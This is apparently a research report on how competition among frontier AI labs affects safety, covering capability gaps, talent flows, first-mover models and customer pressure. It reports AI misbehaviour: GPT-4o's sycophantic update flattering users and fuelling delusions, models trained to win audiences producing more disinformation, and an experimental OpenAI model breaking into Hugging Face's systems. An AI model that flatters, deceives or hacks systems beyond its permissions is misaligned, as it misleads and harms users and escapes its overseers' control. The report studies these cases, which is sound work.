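The ECI lag for GLM-5.2 is measured from when Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, first beat its score. For both models, the lag is at least twice as long on the ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on both measures. The newsletter Interconnects expected it to be the closest open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1.

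Forward-looking estimates give longer gaps. The blogger scaling01 put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, at about 161 on the ECI and projected that Moonshot would reach that score in late December, 8.6 months later. The trend for Chinese developers as a group gave a gap of 11 months. These projections extend a straight line through a handful of models, so a single strong release could change them.

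According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times. On the ECI, however, every leader since September 2024 has been American. Different tests can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether Chinese developers have ever been ahead.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. In late April 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 Pro was five ECI points ahead of Anthropic's best generally available model. At the usual rate of progress, that is a lead of more than four months, but Anthropic nearly closed it in 47 days by releasing Fable 5.

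Anthropic had been much closer to OpenAI than its public scores suggested. Its employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the launch. The best public model at the time scored about 156. If that early version was as good as the one Anthropic launched, Anthropic may have been ahead of OpenAI in March, when it seemed to be behind. However, scaling01 warns that the two versions may have differed, and OpenAI presumably had unreleased models too.

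The gap between public and internal models may have grown since then. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The report, summarised in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

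Public evidence shows some of what companies' internal models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But such results don't show which company has the better internal model, or by how much.

Hidden models can also mislead developers. Suppose two companies are level and each keeps its newest model internal for two months. If each compares its own internal model with the other's public one, both will think they are two months ahead, which might make them more relaxed than they should be. A company that instead assumes its rival is hiding an even better model would feel more pressure than the true gap justifies.

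The public gap between leading models also shrinks when the leaders hold models back. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training their next models, and that legal uncertainty about releases explained much of Kimi K3's apparent progress. Artificial Analysis published scores for both new models in early September. If scaling01 was right, the July rankings were more than six weeks out of date, almost as long as a typical lead lasts.

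Gaps between release dates are hard to use for predicting how careful developers are, because careful testing delays release and so changes the gap. If a developer finishes a model three months before its rival, its public lead is two months if it tests for one month and zero if it tests for three. A researcher who compared only release dates could conclude that small leads make developers careful, when this developer's large lead gave it time to test.

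Safeguards can also lower a model's scores, so stricter ones could make a developer look further behind than it is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of the Artificial Analysis index's tasks to an older, weaker model. Studies of corner-cutting would ideally use the date when a developer finishes training a model, but companies seldom publish it.

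### Gap, turnover or number of near-equals

Turnover is probably the worst of these measures of pressure. It rises when a company replaces its own leading model, even if no rival is close. It also depends heavily on how often companies release small improvements. A median lead of seven weeks need not mean intense competition, since it is compatible with OpenAI holding first place for more than 90% of 21 months.

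The number of near-equals is more useful, because each of them might release a better model while a developer is still testing. If each rival has a 20% chance of doing so in a given month, independently of the others, a developer with one rival has a 20% chance of losing the lead that month, and a developer with four has a 59% chance. But the count depends on how close to the top a company must be to qualify. On the September scores, two companies were within two points of the top and three were within five. The count also doesn't measure how much time any one of them has.

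The gap in months is a better measure than turnover or the number of near-equals, as long as researchers measure it separately for each developer and use more than one index. It is in the same units as the decision about how long to test a model. Its main weakness is that hidden models distort it, but they distort the other two measures as well. Researchers could also count the rivals within a month or two of each developer, which would help to distinguish a leader with one close challenger from a leader with four.

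## Does competition for researchers speed the race or restrain it?

A follower can close a capability gap by working out the leader's methods or by hiring someone who already knows them. Few people have helped train a leading model, and companies compete hard for them. This competition could speed up a safety race, because researchers who change jobs take their knowledge to a rival. It could also slow the race, because researchers who can easily find another job are in a strong position to object to careless work.

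### Counting top researchers

The most natural measure of talent concentration would be each company's share of the world's best AI researchers. Nobody seems to have published these shares for the frontier developers, and people would disagree about whom to count. Journalists writing about top researchers usually mean people who led well-known projects or received enormous offers. Data companies rely on job titles and employment records, so their figures cover many more people, most of whom aren't famous.

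Zeki Data, a British firm, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's findings. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, uses a platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals in all industries. Fortune (2025) reports the retention rates SignalFire found for people hired in the previous two years.

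| Company | Recent hires retained (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki, 2025) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | – | 3 | – |

Hires per departure is a poor measure of how well a company keeps its staff, because fast growth raises it. If two companies with 1,000 researchers each lost 100 in a year, the one that hired 200 would have a ratio of 2, and the one that hired 1,100 would have a ratio of 11. Anthropic still retains staff better than OpenAI after allowing for growth. If the last two columns described the same year, Anthropic would lose about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start, and OpenAI about 21.

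Many people who leave go straight to a competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration in AI hiring across the whole economy, using job titles and descriptions in employment records to identify AI workers. The top tenth of firms received 55.8% of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But the firms at the centre of the network of AI job moves changed often. In the United States, about 73% of them kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% for other kinds of work. The data stop in 2022 and cover firms such as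 Walmart and General Motors, so they are weak evidence about today's frontier developers.

### Knowledge that moves with people

Some researchers have worked for several rivals in quick succession. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in 2026 after a period at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and by August had left for Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Such moves plausibly shorten leads, but this is hard to show. Li and colleagues found that a firm whose position in the network was one standard deviation more central was worth about 2.3% more the next year, even after they accounted for the size of its AI workforce. That could be because new staff brought knowledge with them, or because good researchers were joining firms that were already doing well.

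Even if job moves shorten leads, the effect on safety is unclear. A leader with a close follower has less time for tests. But a leader that expects its methods to reach rivals within months has less to gain from being first, which in Gan's race model would give it less reason to hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Companies also try to stop knowledge from leaving. Nolan reports that DeepMind introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. The rules also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. If competition caused that change, the change is a form of corner-cutting, since outsiders learn less about the models. The rules may not have protected the company's lead, either. Zeki's founder points out that DeepMind's recruitment worsened at about the same time,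 and many researchers had joined because they wanted to publish.

### What high pay does

Pay for the most sought-after researchers has risen sharply. OpenAI has given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a reported Meta package of more than $200 million for one Apple researcher and mentions growing pay among the commercial pressures on developers.

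Higher pay for researchers means a company needs more revenue, which could give it a reason to release models sooner. Pay probably adds little to this pressure compared with the cost of chips. A thousand bonuses of $1.5 million would total $1.5 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026.

Paying people in shares may matter more. Researchers whose savings are mostly company stock lose money if a release slips and a rival takes the customers, so they may be less inclined to ask for another month of tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission, according to a source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work, which gives them a reason to earn as much as possible soon. We can only guess whether any of this makes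 staff less cautious.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta made the most expensive attempt to reach the frontier by hiring. After its Llama 4 model flopped in 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab (Fortune, 2026). *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) treats the investment as a way to hire Wang and the best of Scale's safety and evaluation staff. Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, most of them from OpenAI, and some of its offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

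Keeping people was harder. Gizmodo reported that at least eight people had left the new lab about two months into the campaign, though some of them had been at Meta for years.

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models on most benchmarks, but Meta improved it quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) scores the July version at 53 points, the August version at 57 and a September preview at 62. The preview's score put Meta behind only Anthropic's best models.

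That position didn't last. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored the same September model at 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. In October, Meta released a larger model called Muse Wonder. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the model "brings us to the frontier". Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (2026) puts Muse Wonder at 44, which is 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and gives no score for the companion model, Muse Wonder Full.

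So the campaign probably helped make Meta a serious competitor again, but it had not given Meta the lead by late 2026. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the new researchers, because Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks, and Kan and colleagues projected that it would have more AI computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. After losing researchers to Meta, OpenAI still held first place on Epoch AI's index for most of the following year.

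In July, Kan and colleagues warned that Meta's prospects would be much worse if it let its top researchers leave. Two months later it lost Andrew Tulloch, one of its best-paid recruits. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. Meta had reportedly once offered him up to $1.5 billion (InternetUA, *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic*, 2026). He turned that down, joined later on undisclosed terms, and then went to Anthropic to work on making models more efficient. A company that buys expertise this way may end up passing some of it on to a rival.

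All of this evidence concerns speed. None of it compares how carefully Meta, or the companies it hired from, tested models before and after the campaign.

### How many people work on safety

Capability teams may be able to outbid safety teams for the same people. Meta's recruitment of evaluators from Scale might be an example, although the evaluators may have continued doing safety work at Meta. If this happens often, safety teams should shrink relative to other research teams when competition for staff intensifies.

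The available figures on safety staffing are too inconsistent to check. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only 15 full-time safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at DeepMind, out of about 600 people doing technical safety work worldwide.

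The two counts for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13, and the company probably didn't hire that many safety researchers in six months. The lower count covers technical research and is based partly on what each team has published. Olson's count may include people who write policies or look for misuse. Safety staff as a percentage of all staff is also a misleading measure, because it falls when a company doubles its sales force, even if its safety work is unchanged.

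Researchers could track safety hiring through job advertisements, which companies publish continually. But as Epoch AI points out, advertisements show which jobs a company wants to fill, and one listing might lead to ten hires or none.

### Staff who leave over safety

Competition for researchers might restrain a careless company, because researchers who dislike its approach to safety can quit. The threat of their leaving should have some effect if they can see how careful the company is and would be hard to replace. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, has the best retention figures. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers and said that employees were staying anyway.

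Anthropic was also growing very fast and offering shares before a stock market listing, so its success with recruits may have little to do with safety. Current and former DeepMind employees who explained the recent departures to Nolan mentioned cash offers, low morale, shares in rival companies and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Losing staff because it is behind in the race would push a company to hurry.

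Some departures were clearly about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety there were being "increasingly marginalized". By his count, departures that year had reduced the number of such people from about 30 to about 16. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI then broke up the team. The immediate result was less safety research at OpenAI and a stronger competitor. Departures like these also remove the people most likely to object next time. They may have embarrassed OpenAI into taking more care later, but that effect is hard to separate from other pressures on the company.

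The founding of Anthropic raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its founders left OpenAI after two to four years there, partly over disagreements about safety. They started Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index. Their departure added a rival, but race models differ on whether an extra rival makes the others less careful.

A new company founded over safety concerns could still improve its competitors' behaviour by demonstrating careful development or by cooperating with them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, which Felstead cites as an example of cooperation between rivals. *Pathways to AGI* is more pessimistic, because it describes frontier developers as an insular group with shared assumptions about safety. A company founded by people from that group may have the same blind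 spots as the one they left. Nobody can observe how careful OpenAI would have been if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

A company founded to focus on safety can still lose staff to competitors. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, which he co-founded, to start Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta hired away the new company's chief executive.

Frequent moves between companies might also make the rivalry less bitter. A researcher who has friends at a competitor, and could be working there next year, may mind less if that competitor wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lower enmity and make the race safer. But it seems more likely to change the attitudes of individual researchers than those of the executives and investors who decide when to release a model.

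### Talent flows and the capability gap

Talent flows would be a useful early warning if they changed before capability gaps did. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic had the highest ratio of hires to departures in 2025 and the highest-scoring model in late 2026. But DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026, and Google was still within five points of the lead that November.

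Zeki also reports that DeepMind is losing ground in language models and related systems, because 19.2% of the people who left in the past year specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But at two hires per departure, about 31 of these specialists would arrive for every 19 who left. DeepMind probably didn't end up with fewer specialists, though it may have lost experience. Researchers also like to join a company that is winning, so their moves between companies can result from the capability gap as well as cause it.

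There is no good evidence that talent concentration predicts corner-cutting better than the capability gap does, and most of the evidence on departures is anecdotal. A more useful measure might be how often safety researchers leave a company compared with its other researchers. A sudden rise could mean that people who see the work up close have become worried, which the capability gap doesn't measure, and it might appear before outsiders notice shorter tests or weaker safeguards. But safety teams are small and hard to define, so five resignations would be a third of OpenAI's safety researchers by the lower count and 2.5% by the higher one.

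## What does competition for users and customers do to safety?

Even a developer with a leading model needs revenue from customers to pay for the next one. Competition for customers could make developers more careful if people avoid unsafe products, or more hurried if people stay with the first good product they try. It can also lead developers to build models that flatter and exaggerate, because these sometimes sell better than truthful ones.

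### Who has the users

Estimates of ChatGPT's share of the consumer chatbot market in 2026 range from 46% to 81%, mainly because they count different things. In June, the analytics firm Sensor Tower gave ChatGPT 46.4%, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3% (Monavista Daily, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*, 2026). ChatGPT had never before fallen below half (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). Sensor Tower seems to count monthly users, so anyone who uses two chatbots is counted twice. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, and dividing each figure by its share gives the same total of about 2.4 billion.

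Graphite, a marketing firm, counts sessions on websites and apps instead. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September. Combining the two sources gives an average of about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user. The average for Gemini users was at most about 22, even if Gemini had every session that ChatGPT did not. The HHI is a little over 3,000 for users and more than 6,600 for sessions.

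Neither count measures business customers or coding tools well, because a bank can build a model into its own software, and a programmer's coding tool can send thousands of requests in a day, without anyone opening a chatbot. Spending would be a better measure, but reliable current shares are hard to find, partly because cloud companies resell the same models. Anthropic would probably rank higher on spending than it does among consumers, since Monavista Daily describes Claude as a tool that people choose for work.

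### Why it can pay to release first

Revenue from customers must eventually cover much of a developer's spending on computing. If customers could switch freely to the best model, a company that tested for an extra month would lose a month of sales and then win its customers back. A first-mover advantage makes the loss last longer.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) discusses several sources of this advantage. Users' requests and corrections show a developer where its model fails, especially on unusual requests. ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations for this purpose, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint against the company (2026). Assistants also adapt to their users' habits. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024, and someone who leaves has to start again with a chatbot that has no information about them.

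These effects may be modest. Choi and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that user data gives a company little protection when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops improving the model. They also mention a feedback loop in which a company uses its best model to write code for the next one. This gives the company a reason to build a good model early, but not to release it early, since its own staff can use the model before release.

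ChatGPT still had the most users three and a half years after its launch, whereas leads in capability have typically lasted only weeks since early 2024. This suggests that users switch chatbots more slowly than benchmark rankings change. But ChatGPT's lead may show the benefit of launching the first popular chatbot, which no company can do again, rather than of releasing a new model a month before a rival. Its falling share also suggests that many people are willing to try other chatbots.

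### Deploy now or test first

Choi and colleagues model how a first-mover advantage affects safety testing. Two firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either deploys its product or holds it back to test it. Deployment reveals for certain whether the product is safe, because an unsafe product causes harm immediately. The firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product before the second period. Testing avoids that harm, but the firm gives up a period of sales, and the test may miss the danger.

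If only one firm deploys early and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other firm arrives. The firms' risks are correlated because developers use similar methods, so if one product is safe, the other probably is too.

Here is a small case with invented numbers. A safe product earns $100 million per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker $450 million. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Deploying without a test therefore loses money on average in the first period:

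0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 = −10

Suppose tests are perfect and the correlation between the two risks is 0.5. The chance that both products are safe is then 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 72%. If both firms deploy early, each gets half the market and pays half of what an unsafe product would otherwise cost it. The table shows one firm's expected earnings over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| Share the first mover keeps | If the rival tests: deploy / test | If the rival deploys: deploy / test | What happens |
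|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.4 / 44 | 39 / 29.6 | Both deploy |
| 60% | 41.2 / 44 | 39 / 36.8 | Both deploy or both test |
| 55% | 37.6 / 44 | 39 / 40.4 | Both test |

If the first mover gets a 70% share, each firm does better by deploying early, whatever its rival does. Each ends up with $39 million, but would have had $44 million if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

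With a 60% share, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to do the same. The paper attributes this kind of race to the fear of missing out. The firms could also both settle on testing, which they would both prefer, but neither can safely test alone.

Each firm weighs the expected gain from moving first against the expected cost of deploying early. The gain is the value of the extra market share multiplied by the chance that both products are safe, since otherwise there would be no competitor to take share from. At 60%, that is 0.72 × 0.1 × 100, or $7.2 million. Deploying early costs a firm $10 million on average if it does so alone and $5 million if both do, because they share the loss. Both firms deploy early if the gain is above $10 million and test if it is below $5 million. Between those amounts, each does what it expects the other to do.

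More similar technology makes a race more likely. If the first mover keeps 65%, the gain is $9.6 million when the risks are unrelated and $12 million when they are identical. With identical risks, the firms race even if neither fears that the other will.

The fear-driven race depends heavily on the assumption that a firm with half the customers pays for half the harm. That is reasonable for bad medical advice, where the harm grows with the number of people who receive it, but much less so for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where one customer is enough to cause the harm. If each firm had to pay the full $450 million whenever its own product was unsafe, only one firm would deploy early in the 70% case, and neither would in the 60% case.

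### Waiting for a rival to find out

When tests are unreliable, a firm may prefer to let its competitor discover the danger. Suppose the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The chance of danger is now 25%, a test catches an unsafe product only 80% of the time, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. If one firm deploys and the other waits, the first expects $3.75 million and the second $33.75 million. The second expects more because it learns from the first firm's deployment whether its own product is safe, while the first bears the loss if the products are unsafe.

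Each firm therefore waits whatever the other does, and expects a profit of $17.25 million. Their combined profit is $34.5 million, but it would have been $37.5 million if at least one had deployed. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the firms. Waiting is the better outcome if an unsafe product would do enough damage to the public.

The same competition can make firms hurry or delay, depending on how likely danger is. For a given first-mover advantage, the paper finds that firms tend to race when the chance of danger is fairly low and to wait for each other when it is higher. When it is very high, no firm deploys early, with or without competition.

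Making firms pay more for harm helps, but does not end the race. A firm without competitors ignores both the harm it doesn't pay for and the benefit that customers get without paying. Choi and colleagues show that these have opposite effects, which cancel out if the firm pays the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the customers' benefit as a multiple of the firm's profit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, it should pay a third of the harm. Two competing firms with that liability could still race, because each would want the larger market share. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest also reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, and think direct rules on deployment may be necessary too.

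The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. A company can do that with a chatbot update, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The model also lets firms choose only when to release a product, not how much to spend on making it safe, so it covers shorter testing but leaves out most other kinds of corner-cutting.

### Training models to win an audience

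Competition for customers can also affect safety by changing what companies train their models to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another AI model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message.

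El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and a separate AI model checked the messages they wrote for problems. The table shows how often it found problems before and after training with text feedback.

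| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the best-known result, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. An increase of about three posts in every hundred would matter a great deal to a company that publishes millions of them.

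The paper's main claim is that models become less honest as they become more successful, but its results support this less well than its summary suggests. After training, Qwen's sales pitches were less accurate but won only 50.5% of contests against the untrained version, so the extra misrepresentation barely helped. Llama's social media posts won 52.4% of contests while containing less disinformation than before. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

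Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So pleasing the simulated customers carried over to real people, at least for sales. But the main comparison is between trained and untrained models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from competing for approval. Training on randomly picked messages might also have made the models less accurate.

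### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

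In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had started rewarding the model during training for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) found relatively thin, the company had admitted that it "focused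 too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users liked the model.

This episode is good evidence that a company can override testers' warnings to please users. It is weaker evidence of corner-cutting driven by competition, because OpenAI's account does not mention any rival. A monopolist would also want people to enjoy its chatbot, and might train it on the same thumbs-up ratings. Rivals probably make users' approval more valuable, since annoyed users can switch, but nobody has measured by how much.

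### What the states allege

OpenAI has admitted only a small part of what American states now accuse it of. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their claims that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence.

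The Florida complaint describes the commercial motive in the most detail. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations because longer conversations produce more training data, sell more subscriptions and raise the company's value. In one of its examples, a man who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough upgraded to a paid subscription after ChatGPT told him he would need it to develop his theory.

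These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI has said some of the same things itself, including that GPT-4o's answers became too supportive and that user ratings probably contributed. But OpenAI describes the sycophancy as a mistake, while Florida describes it as a feature meant to manipulate people. Internal documents about the company's goals could help settle that disagreement. The update that OpenAI withdrew was live for only a few days, so it can't explain all the harm that the complaint attributes to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024.

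OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards introduced in August. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of those safeguards did not work as intended.

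OpenAI also said that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". In August, Meta agreed to new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Both companies have an obvious interest in sharing the burden, but the theory of safety races would also predict these requests.

### When customers reward care

Customers can also push developers to be more careful. A hospital or bank has more reason than a casual user to ask for test results before buying, and can demand a contract that provides compensation if something goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, and users' reactions were part of the evidence against the update. A company that expects that kind of embarrassment has a commercial reason to test more carefully.

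*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's customers from those that harm other people. Markets discipline companies better for the first kind, because customers who expect to be harmed will pay less or go elsewhere. A business that buys an AI model will worry about leaked data and wrong answers, but it has little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

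Insurers could fill some of that gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careless developers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. But insurance weakens a developer's reason to be careful, since somebody else will pay. Insurers also sometimes underprice risks to win business, which moves the competitive pressure from AI to insurance.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurance could reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents, but probably won't without government action. Trout proposes requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. A single insurer would not need to lower its standards to keep customers.

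Demand for safety can even encourage early release. Choi and colleagues point out that the first mover's extra market share can be seen as a reward for a product that has proved safe in use. If buyers trust a record of real use more than a laboratory test, a developer has to release its product to start building that record. Customer demand would lead to more testing only if customers valued independent tests done before release.

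A reputation for safety doesn't remove the pressure either. Choi and colleagues cite the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safety research staff in February 2026. Sharma wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In the quoted passage, Sharma doesn't specify whether those pressures came from customers, rivals or something else.

### Harm to users and catastrophic risk

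The evidence that competition for users and customers directly affects safety is strongest for harm to users. User ratings and engagement influence how a developer trains its chatbot, and the people using the chatbot are the ones harmed. In April 2025, OpenAI also treated this kind of harm less strictly than others. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, and it had separate checks for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and they did not hold up a release. The sycophancy episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI let users' approval override its tests for catastrophic risks.

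Competition for users and customers is less directly linked to catastrophe. Revenue from customers pays for the chips that make models more capable, and a company that fears losing customers may release a dangerous model too soon. A model that learns to tell people what they want to hear may also become harder to supervise. But a profitable business gives a developer more to lose.

State officials have begun to treat the two kinds of harm together. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's experimental models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A group of 15 states blames inadequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The October lawsuits also mention AI models that hacked other companies, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states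 want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states blame the pursuit of profit for both kinds of harm, but efforts to keep chatbot users talking don't explain the break-in. If competition for customers contributed to it, it probably did so by making OpenAI move faster.

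Market share is a poor guide to how much pressure an AI company is under to hurry. ChatGPT's share of users could stay the same for a year while its users became much more willing to leave, which would give OpenAI a stronger reason to hurry. A better measure would be how many customers move to a rival in the weeks after the rival releases a better model, and how many return when their old supplier catches up. A company that releases late would lose only a few weeks of sales if most customers return, but if few do, an extra month of testing could make it lose customers for years.

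## Do release dates show rivals rushing each other?

A developer that expects to lose customers to a rival's new model has a reason to release its own sooner. If developers often acted on this, their releases would be closer together than expected by chance. Over the past year, the leading releases as a whole have not been. Better evidence of rushing comes from a few launches where people inside the company described how it set the date.

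### A year of leading releases

The table lists each new model from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that was its company's most capable when released. It leaves out cheaper models and those open only to selected partners, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date | Model | Company | Days to next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 6 |
| Mon 24 Nov | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 17 |
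| Thu 11 Dec | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 56 |
| Thu 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 |
| Thu 5 Feb | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 14 |
| Thu 19 Feb | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 14 |
| Thu 5 Mar | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 42 |
| Thu 16 Apr | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7 |
| Thu 23 Apr | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 35 |
| Thu 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 12 |
| Tue 9 Jun | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 30 |
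| Thu 9 Jul | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 54 |
| Tue 1 Sep | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2 |
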